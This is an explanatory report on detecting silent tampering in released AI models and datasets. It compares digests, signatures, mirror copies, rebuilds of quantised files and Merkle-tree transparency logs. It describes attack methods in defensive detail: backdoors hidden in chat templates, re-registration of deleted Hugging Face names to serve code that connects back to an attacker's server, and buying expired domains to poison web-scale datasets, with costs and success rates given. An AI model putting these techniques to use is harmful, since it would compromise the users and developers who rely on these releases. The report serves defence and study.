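# Detecting silent tampering in released AI models and datasets by comparing independent copies, public logs and rebuilds

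## How models and datasets are published, and what silent tampering means

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone may download and run. Companies, universities and hobbyists publish these models, and the datasets used to train and test them, on hosting services, the largest of which is Hugging Face. Users who download a release usually have no direct way to tell whether they received the files its owner originally published. Weight files are gigabytes in size and unreadable to humans, and a small edit may not show in ordinary use.

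Independent parties can help detect silent tampering by comparing the copies they hold, entering each release in a public log that nobody can rewrite without detection, or having a user's software refuse a file until enough of them vouch for it. Digital libraries and the web's certificate system relied on checks like these before anyone proposed them for AI models. How well they work for AI models depends on what a release contains and what it takes to establish that two releases are the same.

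### What a released model contains

A language model is usually published as a folder of files. The weight files take up nearly all of the space and hold billions of numbers in a binary format such as Safetensors. According to *Xet*, Hugging Face's page on its storage system, model and dataset files are gigabytes or larger, and a few are terabytes. A small configuration file records the shape of the network (how many layers, how wide) so that software can assemble the weights into a working model. The tokenizer files specify how to cut text into tokens, the numbered word fragments that the model takes as input.

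Models built for conversation also need a chat template, because a language model processes a single sequence of tokens and has no built-in way to distinguish speakers. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the template as a short program that converts a dialogue into the exact format of text and role markers that the developer used in training. It runs on every call, before the model receives the user's input, so someone who edits it can add text to every prompt without changing the model's weights.

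Some releases also include ordinary Python code. According to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026), developers who invent a new network design must ship the code that defines how the weights interact. The loading software runs this code on the user's machine if the user has turned on a setting that allows it.

Many people never download the folder in this form. Developers typically publish full-precision weights, and volunteers then make quantised copies, which store each number in fewer bits (often about four) so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. GGUF, the most common format for these copies, packs the weights, tokenizer settings and chat template into one file. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files in roughly 180,000 Hugging Face repositories. So the original developer often didn't make the file that a user needs to check for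 tampering.

### What a released dataset contains

Some datasets, such as Wikipedia's regular dumps, are published as complete snapshots of their content. Others are published only as an index, a list of web addresses with a caption or label for each, and each user downloads the content from those addresses. LAION-5B, for example, pairs about five billion image addresses with captions, and the images themselves total several hundred terabytes. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, give storage cost, privacy and copyright as the reasons for publishing only an index.

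An index fixes the list of links, but the content at those links can change. Whoever controls a web page decides what the next downloader receives, and control can pass to a stranger when a domain registration lapses. Two research groups that use the same list a year apart can therefore train on different images. *Public Domain 12M* (2024), an image dataset, archives the pictures themselves for this reason. It replaces any image that has to be removed with one from a reserve of about 25 million others, so even an archived dataset can have several versions.

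### Names that move and digests that do not

Hugging Face stores a release in a repository. The repository's name combines the account name of its owner, a person or an organisation, with a title, as in "julien-c/EsperBERTo-small". Each saved change creates a new revision with a long identifier called the commit hash, and older revisions stay in the history.

If a user requests a file without giving a revision, they get the latest version from the branch called "main", according to Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub*. Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* gives an example in which "main" first points to revision aaaaaa and, after an update, to bbbbbb, so the same request returns different files before and after the update.

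A user can instead ask for a tag, such as "v1.0", or for a full commit hash. The owner can point a tag at different files, even though tags look fixed. *ScatSpotter* (2024), a dataset paper on photographs of dog droppings, labels its Hugging Face versions with dated tags but notes that they may not lead to the expected version.

Movable names also exist outside Hugging Face. Commercial providers offer aliases such as "gpt-4o" next to dated snapshots such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20". *LLM Code Smells* (2026) points out that the weights, prompts and safety filters behind an alias can change without notice. The developers of BERT, an early language model, advised anyone reproducing their work to download the latest Wikipedia dump, but a new dump came out twice a month. Hugging Face now offers Storage Buckets, which hold changeable files and keep no history.

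A digest is a name that cannot move. It is a short fingerprint that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common choice, turns an input of any length into 256 bits, which people write as 64 characters. Here are the first sixteen characters for two five-letter words that differ in one byte:

| Input | SHA-256 digest begins |
|---|---|
| hello | 2cf24dba5fb0a30e |
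| Hello | 185f8db32271fe25 |

Changing one byte in a ten-gigabyte weight file changes its digest. In *Sentry*, which presents a system for checking models as they load, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) list two properties that make digests useful for security. It is infeasible in practice to find two inputs with the same digest, or to work back from a digest to an input that produces it. An attacker therefore cannot, in practice, adjust a doctored file until its digest matches the original's.

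A repository's history also relies on digests. For each large file, the repository stores a small pointer that, according to Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview*, contains the file's SHA-256 digest and size. The commit hash is a digest that covers these pointers, so a full commit hash also identifies the exact weights. In the cache guide's EsperBERTo example, the README's hash changes in the second revision while the 321-megabyte weight file's hash stays the same, so anyone with both revisions can see which file changed.

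A mismatched digest doesn't show how much a file changed or whether the change does any harm. This matters most for datasets of web addresses, where the obvious safeguard is to publish a digest beside each address and discard any download that doesn't match. Six of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied adopted this check after the researchers contacted their maintainers. Of 3.3 million images that the researchers had downloaded in 2018 for one dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their old digests, so a strict check would have kept a third of the dataset. Resizing or re-encoding an image is enough to break the match. Looser fingerprints that tolerate small visual changes would keep more images, but an attacker can craft images to fool them.

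### What a signature adds

A digital signature links a digest to a publisher. The publisher computes the digest of a release and signs it with a private key that only the publisher holds. Gan and Ghodsi describe how a user recomputes the digest from the files received, then uses the matching public key to check the signature against it. A host that swaps the files cannot produce a valid signature for the replacements. The discussion of the mathematics of logs covers how signing tools connect keys to people and record signatures publicly.

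A signature protects only the files it covers. Publishers often sign just part of a release, such as the weights, and *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) shows that the signature then doesn't protect against later edits to templates and metadata. Signing the whole bundle and verifying it when the model runs protects those files too. A newer standard, OpenSSF Model Signing, covers the digests of the files in a model's directory, and NVIDIA uses it to sign the models in its catalogue. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that enforcement at download is still manual.

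Quantised copies are harder to verify because the developer's signature on the full-precision weights does not cover files that others derive from them. The converter can sign the new file, but a dishonest converter's signature would also be valid. As Liu and Tsai (2026) observe in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, the signature establishes only who made the file.

### What counts as silent tampering

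Silent tampering here means changing a published model or dataset without renaming it or announcing the change. People worry most about backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger, perhaps a particular phrase. On all other inputs the model behaves like the original, so ordinary testing will probably miss the backdoor. Comparing files works without guessing the trigger, but it has to cover every part of the release, since Fogel and colleagues built working backdoors by altering only the chat template.

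Announced updates differ from silent tampering, even when they are large. In late 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to images of child abuse in LAION-5B. LAION, the organisation that publishes the dataset, took it offline and later released a revision under a new name, Re-LAION-5B. LAION stated that it had removed 2,236 links, leaving 5,526,641,167 text-link pairs, and explained how it had found the links. According to Heise's news report *RE-LAION-5B*, the new dataset includes a digest as well as an address for each image.

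Accidents can also leave a user with the wrong bytes. *Theia* (2026) rebuilt an image collection from its list of web addresses and had to guard against partial downloads and error pages saved as images. Downloading again often fixes such damage, whereas a file altered on the host has the same wrong digest every time.

In a lookalike upload, an attacker publishes a separate model under a name that resembles a famous one. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) cites reports of this on Hugging Face. Comparing copies of the genuine model won't detect the attack, because the genuine model is unchanged.

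"Tampering" can also mean changes that users make to a model after downloading it, such as retraining it to remove safeguards, as in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Such a change counts as silent tampering only if someone passes off the modified model as the original release.

The definition leaves out motive because a changed digest doesn't reveal it. An owner who corrects a typo in a configuration file without telling anyone and an attacker who has stolen the owner's password both leave a new digest under an old name. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate, though the cause will sometimes be harmless. The next section covers who might make such changes and from what position.

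### The reference digest

A digest can only prove that two files are the same. To learn whether a download is the original, the user needs a reference digest that they trust as belonging to the original release, and getting it is most of the difficulty.

The host's own page is the most convenient source for a file's digest, but it is a poor one because someone who can replace the file there can often replace the digest too, so the two still match. Pinning a commit hash has the same weakness if the user copied the hash from the host after the change. A digest that the user recorded at first download will reveal any later change but no earlier one. Model cards, the descriptive pages that accompany releases, don't solve the problem either, because readers must take their contents at face value, as Meiklejohn and colleagues stress. There is also no agreed place to look. *When Model Release Meets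 Model Reuse* (2026) finds information about a model's origins scattered across Hugging Face, GitHub and academic papers.

Publishing the digest somewhere the host does not control helps a good deal. The paper *ScatSpotter* includes identifiers for two versions of its dataset on IPFS and BitTorrent. These file-sharing networks locate content by its digest, so a request can fail but cannot return the wrong files. The reader still needs a genuine copy of the paper.

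The same regress affects address lists. Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing a digest for each image, but they acknowledge that this works only if the maintainer is honest and gives everyone the same index. A forged index would contain the digests of forged images. With signatures, the user needs the publisher's real public key, and a thief who has the private key can sign anything. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose recording signatures in a transparency log, a public record that anyone can check to confirm that entries are only ever added, so that users can be sure of seeing the same version as everyone else.

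### Copy checks and rebuild checks

"Independent replication" can mean two different procedures, and they catch different things.

A copy check compares the files, or just their digests, held by several parties. These may be organisations that keep and serve full copies, known as mirrors, or people who downloaded early. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. Casper and colleagues treat this as a difficulty for managing risk, but it helps copy checks because old copies survive beyond the reach of anyone who later alters the host. The strength of the evidence depends on when and where each party got its copy. If ten mirrors refresh from the same host every night, they will all have picked up yesterday's change, so their agreement adds little to the host's own assurance. A copy check also cannot detect a backdoor that the publisher included in the first release, because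 every copy contains it.

A rebuild check produces the artefact again from its declared inputs and compares the result with the release. The practice comes from software, where it is called reproducible builds. According to figures Liu and Tsai cite, Debian, a free operating system, can now rebuild over 96% of its packages byte for byte under deliberately varied conditions. For a quantised model, the checker would run the same conversion on the full-precision weights with the same settings, then see whether the digest of the result matches that of the released GGUF file.

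A rebuild needs no earlier copy of the file, so it can reveal tampering that a converter did before the first upload, when every copy already contains the change. It does need a complete record of the inputs, which for models includes details such as how the conversion software was compiled. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories and found that none recorded enough. A rebuild also reproduces anything wrong with its inputs. If the full-precision weights already contain a backdoor, a rebuild from them will exactly match an honestly converted file, so a checker who has rebuilt a GGUF file still needs a reference digest for the weights it came from.

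## Who could alter a release, and which checks would show it

A release passes through several stages between the developer's computers and a user's, and someone could alter it at any of them. Security engineers have already mapped these points for ordinary software, and Meiklejohn and colleagues adapt that map to AI models, with training in place of compiling. The map begins with an unauthorised change to the source and ends with a user loading a compromised package.

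*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers into four groups: a user who misuses the model, an outsider who plants bad training data or distributes a doctored copy, an insider at the developer, and the developer itself. Misuse doesn't change the files, so only the other three matter here.

The table lists five checks against each point of attack, assuming people carry them out properly. The user must have obtained the saved digest before the change or through a channel the attacker doesn't control. For the log check, the user's software must refuse any file that lacks a logged signature from the expected publisher, because otherwise an attacker can leave the file out of the log. Witnesses countersign the state of the log without inspecting the model, so they matter only when the attacker can also falsify the log.

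| Where the change enters | What the attacker must control | Saved digest | Copy check | Log read by a monitor | Threshold of witnesses | Rebuild check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before first publication | The developer's data, code or files | No | No | No | No | Only if the declared inputs are clean |
| Publisher's account or signing identity | A login | Yes, but an honest update looks the same | Yes, against older copies | Yes, if the publisher reads the log | Only if the log is false too | Converted files only |
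| Host | Its servers or staff accounts | Yes | Yes, against copies held elsewhere | Yes | Only if the log is false too | Converted files only |
| Mirror or network path | One mirror, or the connection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the log is false too | Converted files only |
| Different file for one victim | Host, mirror or path, and a way to recognise the victim | Yes, but a first-time user rarely has one | Only if the victim takes part | Yes | Yes, against a false log shown to the victim | Converted files only |
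| Deleted account name | A new registration | Yes | Yes, against older copies | Yes, if the user knows the original signer | Only if the log is false too | Converted files only |
| Conversion by a third party | The converter's own upload | No | No | No | No | Yes, if honest rebuilds are identical |
| Web page listed in a dataset | An expired domain | Yes, with one digest per item | Rarely, since honest copies differ | Only if the log covers every item | Only if the log is false too | No |

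### Changes before first publication

If an insider alters the weights before release, the publisher signs and logs the altered file, and every check that uses the release as its reference will pass. This isn't strictly silent tampering, since nothing changed after publication.

A rebuild could show that the released weights don't follow from the declared data and code, but it would not catch poisoned training data. Zingg and colleagues point out that running the same training pipeline twice on the same data gives different weights, and that very few organisations could pay for a second training run for a large model. A user can check the digests of the weights and the training data, but cannot check that the data produced the weights. Even finding a backdoor in the published data doesn't prove who put it there, because the developer may have collected documents that a stranger had already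 poisoned.

### A stolen account or signing identity

An attacker with the publisher's password for the hosting site can add a new revision to the repository. Saved digests and older copies will reveal the change, but not whether it was a legitimate update. A signature distinguishes a legitimate update from a malicious one, as long as the attacker doesn't also have the login used for signing.

If the attacker has both, the signature verifies. How hard that is depends on the signing system. With Sigstore, the system that Meiklejohn and colleagues propose for models, publishers keep no long-lived key that a thief could copy. According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), the publisher logs in through an identity provider, receives a short-lived certificate, and signs with it, and the signature is recorded in a public log. A thief therefore has to take over a login. Users also need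 to check who signed, because a valid signature could come from anyone. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announces version 1.0 of a model-signing tool, shows a verification command in which the user specifies whose signature they expect and which login service confirms that person's identity.

The log is mainly useful to the real publisher, who can read it and find entries they didn't make. No other check in the table does this for a bogus new version, because there is no earlier copy to compare it with. But the publisher has to read the log, and detection comes too late for anyone who has already installed the file.

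### The host, its mirrors and the network

An intruder at the host can rewrite the revision history along with a file and its digest. This is a realistic risk, given the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which is discussed with the cases that copies and logs missed or could not settle. A digest saved elsewhere, a copy on someone else's disk or the publisher's signature still exposes the change.

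Someone who controls only a mirror is easier to catch, because checking the mirror's copy against the host's own digest is enough to reveal a change. Maintainers of scientific datasets sometimes publish digests for this kind of check. *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* (2026) describes a collection of ultrasound images whose maintainers put a list of digests on Zenodo, a research archive, so that anyone who gets the images from their original sources can compare them with the files used in the study.

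That list uses MD5, an older hash function. *Trainwreck* (2023), which presents an attack on image classifiers' training data, warns that an attacker may be able to pad a poisoned file until its MD5 digest matches the original's, and recommends SHA-256 or SHA-512. This somewhat overstates the risk here, because the practical attacks on MD5 produce two new files with the same digest, and matching a file that somebody else made is far harder. MD5 is therefore most dangerous where the attacker also contributed the original image.

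A mirror can also keep serving an old, genuine release after the publisher has withdrawn it because of a fault. Its digest and signature are still valid. Sigstore's log doesn't help much, since it records who signed a file and not which service delivered it. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* notes that one file uploaded to two registries carries identical signatures. The user has to find out separately which version is current.

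### A different file for one victim

Whoever controls the host, a mirror or the connection can send a doctored file to one account or internet address and the genuine file to everyone else. Comparing well-known mirrors would not reveal this, even over several years, so the victim has to compare the file it received. A first-time downloader has no saved digest to compare it with, so a log helps most in this case.

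If the attacker leaves the doctored file out of the log, the victim's software refuses it. If the attacker has stolen the signing identity and logs the file, the publisher can find the entry. An attacker who also controls the log can hide the entry from the publisher by adding it only to a private version shown to the victim. Witnesses block this by countersigning the log. If the victim's software requires countersignatures from, say, five of eight witnesses, the attacker needs five of them to sign the private version. How many colluding parties such a rule can withstand is a separate question.

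Carlini and colleagues want the same arrangement for datasets. A public log of every address, caption and digest would make it hard for a compromised maintainer to give one group of users a different index.

### Deleted account names

When an owner deletes a Hugging Face account, a stranger can register the same name and upload a model under the old title. Saraf and Balassiano studied this problem in *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025) for Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

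A stranger can take over a model's name on Hugging Face in two ways. In the first, the owner deletes the account, and programs that request the model get an error until someone registers the name. In the second, the owner transfers the model to a new account, perhaps after a merger, and then deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so programs keep working and users have no reason to update their code. Once a stranger registers the old name, the redirect stops working and the same requests fetch the stranger's files. The second case is worse because users never see an error that might prompt them to check.

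Saraf and Balassiano searched the catalogue of Vertex AI, Google's service for running models, and found several models that Google still listed as verified although their owners no longer existed on Hugging Face. They registered one of the vacant names, uploaded a model with code that connected back to their own server, and deployed it through Vertex AI, which gave them access to the isolated environment where the model ran. The same approach worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They removed their test code afterwards. They also searched GitHub and found thousands of projects, some of them popular, that refer to models by names open to re-registration. They told Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose owners have vanished and blocks their deployment.

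Other services have the same weakness. GitHub lets others claim a deleted account's name after 90 days. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025), a study of a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, found 304 renamed GitHub accounts whose old names a stranger could claim, taking over the tools that users reached through those names. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) counted 5,069 deletions of small web applications hosted on Hugging Face in 30 days of 2025. It found at least nine outside websites that still embedded a deleted application in a way that let a newcomer replace it with their own code.

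The attack takes little effort, and so does the defence. If a program specifies a full commit hash as well as a name, the download will either fail or be correct, because the newcomer's repository won't contain that revision unless the newcomer restores the genuine files. Saraf and Balassiano recommend this, along with keeping a private copy of important models and searching code for old model names, which turn up even in comments and default settings. In *SANS Stormcast Friday, September 5th, 2025*, the security instructor Johannes Ullrich (2025) agreed about fixing versions but was less hopeful, observing that people also want the newest model and keep updating, so the protection lapses at each update.

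Signatures help if users know which signer to expect, since re-registering a Hugging Face name doesn't give someone the former owner's signing login. But that login can also lapse. Carlini and colleagues cite past cases in which buyers of expired domains took over the email addresses attached to them, and a signing identity tied to such an address could presumably be taken over the same way. The log would then contain a new signature under an old name after a long gap, but the original publisher, who is best placed to notice it, has left.

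### Copies converted by third parties

Converters can most easily alter a release unnoticed, because users already expect the converted file to differ from the developer's. Casper and colleagues observe that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, and that a single participant in such a chain can introduce a backdoor. Digests, copy checks and log entries only confirm that a user has the converter's file. Comparing two converters' files doesn't show whether either was tampered with, since the converters use different settings and their files would differ anyway.

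The remaining check is a rebuild, which Liu and Tsai analyze. If honest rebuilds always produce identical files, a rebuild exposes any converter that ships something else. If honest rebuilds vary between computers, a mismatch alone doesn't prove tampering, and the checker must judge whether the difference is small enough to be innocent. Liu and Tsai got a targeted edit past a statistical test of that kind, so they want exact matches and propose that converters sign a list of every input and setting. For four repositories from one converter, they rebuilt seven of eight files exactly after supplying the settings that the model cards omitted.

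Even a perfect rebuild does not reveal two kinds of attack, because the rebuilt file matches the published one. The person converting a model can choose a harmful calibration file (statistics that guide which weights to store most precisely) and then run the conversion honestly. Someone can also craft the full-precision weights so that an ordinary conversion brings out harmful behaviour.

### Datasets published as web addresses

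If a dataset is only a list of links, an attacker can change what users download without access to the publisher, the host or any mirror. Carlini and colleagues measured how much of such a dataset an outsider could take over by buying expired domains. They call this "split-view poisoning", where the two views are the images the maintainer collected and those a user downloads later. In this report, a split view instead means different versions shown to different people.

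"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports lookups of every domain in ten datasets, made from two locations in May 2022 and again in August. It counts a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed, and ranks the expired domains that a registrar would sell by images per dollar. With $1,000, a buyer could control at least 0.05% of the images in LAION-400M, a list of 408 million images, and at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, an older list of face images. At 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 41,000 images. Older lists are more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are exposed too. On the day COYO-700M came out, 0.1% of its images were already on domains that $1,000 would buy, since its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it.

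Small shares like these matter because an attacker can poison a model by changing very little of its training data. The researchers replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M, left the captions unchanged, and trained an image model on the result. The model misclassified the image they had targeted in 60% of attempts. When they tried instead to make a safety filter flag a harmless image as obscene, they succeeded more than 90% of the time.

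They also checked whether anyone still downloads the old lists by buying six expired domains per dataset and logging the requests, which they answered only with "not found" errors. To exclude ordinary web crawlers, they counted a download only when one internet address fetched at least 90% of the dataset's links on their domains and at least half of its requests were for those links. Over six months they found more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

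Nobody seems to have tampered with these datasets by buying domains and replacing the images. For one dataset, researchers had the original images, and the only domain that had changed both its owner and its images belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. They found no suspicious domain for LAION-400M, but this evidence is weaker. Nobody had saved the original files, so they compared numerical summaries of the images, and they inspected only a few thousand of the domains with changes.

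The proposed defence, a published digest for each image, stops the attack completely but also rejects harmless changes. Within nine months of LAION-400M's release, about 183 million of its images had changed by the researchers' measure, and none of the changes they examined looked malicious. A strict check would discard all of those images to guard against an attack that has not yet been observed. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the use. A team training a general image model can probably do without half of a huge list, but someone reproducing an earlier result cannot.

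A maintainer also has to compute the digests when collecting the links. Digests computed a year later will match whatever the pages show by then, including anything an attacker has already put there.

Publishers have responded unevenly. Six lists added digests, four from LAION and two from Google (CC3M and CC12M). Digests only help if software checks them, and Carlini and colleagues also added an option to do so to img2dataset, the tool behind about three-quarters of the requests they logged. Two face datasets, FaceScrub and PubFig, had included digests for years, yet of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. Three large lists released in 2023, after the researchers had published their warning, had no digests.

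Comparing copies works poorly for a dataset released as a list of links, because even untampered copies differ. The downloader that *Theia* describes replaces each dead link with another from a reserve of 1.7 million, so two teams that run it a month apart will hold different sets. Its check for partial downloads would also accept a substituted image if the file were complete. Archiving the images, as *Public Domain 12M* does, makes it possible to compare copies again. It also means that the original websites, often run by public institutions, don't have to serve every download.

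An archived snapshot can contain bad material from the start. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker who timed edits to Wikipedia just before its regular dumps could have changed 6.5% of English articles in the dump, leaving aside blocks and limits on editing. Moderators would revert the edits, but the dump would keep them, and its digest would be correct. The researchers suggest that Wikipedia hold each dump for a day and apply moderators' corrections before release. About 90% of reversions would come in time, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait.

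### Reference digests and redundant copies inside a developer

Most of these checks begin at publication, so they don't cover the developer's own systems. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) focus on that earlier stage in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on backdoors in the most advanced models. Among attacks on files, they worry most about a swap, in which someone trains a poisoned model separately and replaces the real one with it. They recommend that developers sign each checkpoint (a saved state of the model during training) and verify it at every later stage. Once the model is in use, they want developers to regularly compare the running weights with a reference digest, ideally through hardware that software cannot override. They also recommend that several people approve each deployment and that someone independent confirm that the deployed model is the approved one.

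For training data, they recommend write-once storage, approval by several people for any change, and copies in separate places whose digests the developer recomputes at intervals. Some tools for models already exist. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* describes an add-on for Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many servers. The add-on verifies a model's signature before a server starts to use it, but only for workloads that an administrator has labelled.

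All of this assumes a clean original. *Trainwreck* notes that comparing digests of training data is reliable only if the defender has a copy that is guaranteed clean. A model still in training has no such original because its weights change constantly, and Banerjee and Aarne say that saving a full record of every training step would probably take too much storage. They also consider poisoned training data the main route for attackers. A digest taken after the poisoning will match the poisoned version, so comparing digests won't reveal the attack.

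The proposals also assume that the people who approve changes are independent of one another. Banerjee and Aarne doubt this of executives, who can often override security controls and influence internal reviews. Redundant copies have the same problem when one company keeps them all. Three data centres under one administrator protect well against a failed disk or an outside intruder who reaches only one of them, but the administrator can change the data in all three, along with the stored digests. The developer of an open-weight model can easily reduce that risk by publishing the reference digest and letting outsiders hold the copies.

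## What the mathematics of public logs guarantees

A user who downloads a model for the first time has no older copy to compare it with, so the reference digest has to come from somewhere public. If it comes from a web page listing every release with its digest, whoever runs the page can change a line, and only someone who had saved the whole list could prove it. A transparency log removes this weakness by using a Merkle tree, which condenses a list of any length into a single 32-byte hash. Anyone who keeps that hash can later use about a kilobyte of extra data to check that a particular entry is in the list, or that entries have only been added.

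The best-documented logs record website certificates. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify the design in full in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* and note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data. The example below uses model releases.

### From entries to one hash

Suppose a log has eight entries, d0 to d7, each recording the digest of one release. The log's software hashes every entry to get eight leaf hashes, H0 to H7. It then hashes neighbouring pairs, so that H0 and H1 give H01, and repeats this on the results until one hash, the root, remains.

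```
                      root
               /                \
          H0123                  H4567
         /     \                /     \
      H01       H23          H45       H67
     /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
    H0   H1   H2   H3      H4   H5   H6   H7
    |    |    |    |       |    |    |    |
    d0   d1   d2   d3      d4   d5   d6   d7
```

With || meaning "joined to", the two rules are:

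- leaf: H5 = SHA-256(0x00 || d5)
- pair: H45 = SHA-256(0x01 || H4 || H5)

The leading byte, 0 for a leaf and 1 for a pair, stops anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. Without it, a log with the 64 bytes of H4 and H5 as a single entry would produce the same H45 as the genuine log, which has two entries in that position.

Eight entries fill the tree evenly. For other numbers, the left side takes the largest power of two smaller than the total, so seven entries split into four and three. The shape depends only on the number of entries, so anyone with the full list can recompute the root.

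Changing one character of d2 changes H2, and therefore H23, H0123 and the root. The log's operator regularly signs the current root together with the number of entries and the time, producing a signed tree head. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* explains that this signature commits the operator to that version of the log, so the operator cannot deny it later.

### The inclusion proof

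An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log without requiring the user to download the rest. Suppose a user has downloaded the model that d5 describes and holds a signed tree head for the eight-entry log. The operator sends the entry's position and three hashes: H4, H67 and H0123. The user's software then works upwards:

1. It computes H5 from d5.
2. It hashes H4 with H5 to get H45.
3. It hashes H45 with H67 to get H4567.
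4. It hashes H0123 with H4567 and compares the result with the signed root.

The user doesn't have to trust the three hashes. Suppose the operator tries to pass off a false entry, x, in place of d5. The calculation from x must end at the signed root, as the calculation from d5 does. Unless someone has found two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, equal results mean equal inputs, so both calculations must have used the same H4567 in the last step. By the same reasoning, they must have used the same H45, the same H5 and finally the same entry, so x must be identical to d5.

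The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each doubling of the log adds one level. A log of 2^30 entries (about a billion) has 30 levels, so a proof needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes.

| Entries in the log | Hashes in an inclusion proof | Size of the proof | Size of all the leaf hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 96 bytes | 256 bytes |
| 1,024 | 10 | 320 bytes | 33 kB |
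| 1,048,576 | 20 | 640 bytes | 34 MB |
| 1,073,741,824 | 30 | 960 bytes | 34 GB |

For logs whose size is not a power of two, these counts are upper limits. In Laurie and colleagues' seven-entry example, the last entry needs only two hashes.

### The consistency proof

An inclusion proof concerns one version of the log. To check that the operator hasn't rewritten older entries, someone has to compare two versions, and a consistency proof lets them do this without downloading either.

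Suppose a monitor saved the signed tree head when the log had six entries and the root was the hash of H0123 and H45. The operator has since added d6 and d7, and now sends the monitor H0123, H45 and H67. The monitor checks that hashing H0123 with H45 gives the root it saved, and that hashing H45 with H67, and then H0123 with the result, gives the new root. Both checks use the same H0123 and H45, which fix the first six entries.

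If the operator had altered d2 in the meantime, the new tree would contain a different H0123. The calculation for the saved root would need the old value and the calculation for the new root would need the new one, so no single value the operator sent could pass both.

The comparison would be even shorter if the monitor had saved the root when the log had four entries. That root would be H0123 itself, so the operator would need to send only H4567. According to Laurie and colleagues, the number of hashes never exceeds the number of levels plus one, so a log with a billion entries needs at most 31 hashes, or 992 bytes.

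A monitor can detect an altered record only if it kept the tree head from before the change. An operator who knows that nobody kept it can alter a record and rebuild the whole tree, and the new tree will pass every test. Certificate Transparency therefore advises users to save tree heads and honest operators to publish theirs widely.

### How the web uses these logs

When a browser connects to a website, the site presents a certificate, a signed document that ties its public key to its domain name. Companies and agencies called certificate authorities issue these documents. Browsers trust hundreds of authorities, and any one of them can normally issue a certificate for any domain, so an attacker needs to fool only the weakest (Dahlberg, Pulls and colleagues, 2018, *Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip*). Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Gossip Protocols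 for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs*, cite unauthorised certificates in Turkey and France. The holder of such a certificate can impersonate the real website and read what its visitors send.

Certificate Transparency makes certificate authorities issue certificates in public. The authority first sends a near-final version of the certificate, called a precertificate, to several logs. Each log's operator returns a signed promise to add it within a fixed period, typically 24 hours. The authority puts these promises into the finished certificate, which the website sends to every browser that connects.

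Chrome rejects a certificate with too few promises from logs. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency* requires two promises for certificates that last up to 180 days and three for longer ones, and at least two must come from logs with different operators. An attacker who wants Chrome to accept an unlogged certificate therefore has to corrupt two log operators as well as a certificate authority. Encryption Consulting's *What Certificate Transparency Is and Why It Matters* adds that since June 2026 Chrome has required authorities to log every precertificate before they issue the certificate.

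A monitor downloads every new log entry, checks that the entries produce the signed root, and alerts domain owners to certificates issued for their domains. An owner who didn't request a certificate can ask the certificate authority to revoke it.

The browser accepts the log operator's signed promise to add a certificate instead of requiring an inclusion proof, because the operator may not have added the entry yet when the website starts using the certificate. Requesting the proof from the log would also reveal which site the user was visiting. Laurie and colleagues would prefer that websites fetch the proofs and send them to browsers.

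A log that promises to add a certificate has the full permitted delay to do so, and it may then serve a tree head that is up to one delay old. A bad certificate can therefore be in use for twice that period, usually two days, before any monitor can see it. A dishonest operator might never add the entry, and nobody will notice unless someone checks that promised entries appear. Chrome has audited promises since March 2021 (Ristić, 2022, *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy*), and in April 2022 it stopped requiring every certificate to appear in a log run by Google.

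### What the proofs establish and what they leave open

An inclusion proof shows that the log with a given root contains a given entry. A consistency proof shows that the log with a newer root still contains every entry covered by an older root, unchanged and in the same order. Both guarantees hold even if the log's operator is dishonest, as long as the hash function is secure.

The proofs don't show that an entry is benign. A log accepts a fraudulent certificate if a recognised authority signed it, and a log of model releases would accept a backdoored model. The proofs also don't show that anyone has checked the entry. According to Laurie and colleagues, a valid promise means only that the domain owner's monitors have had some time to react. The monitors may not have checked, or the authority may have refused to revoke the certificate.

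In *SoK*, a survey of public logging systems, Hicks (2023) argues that publishing information does not by itself hold anyone to account. Hicks cites research on English local government, where accountability weakened after a duty to publish datasets replaced formal audits, because few citizens have the time or training to analyse the data. A log of model releases would have the same problem unless publishers, or services acting for them, read it regularly.

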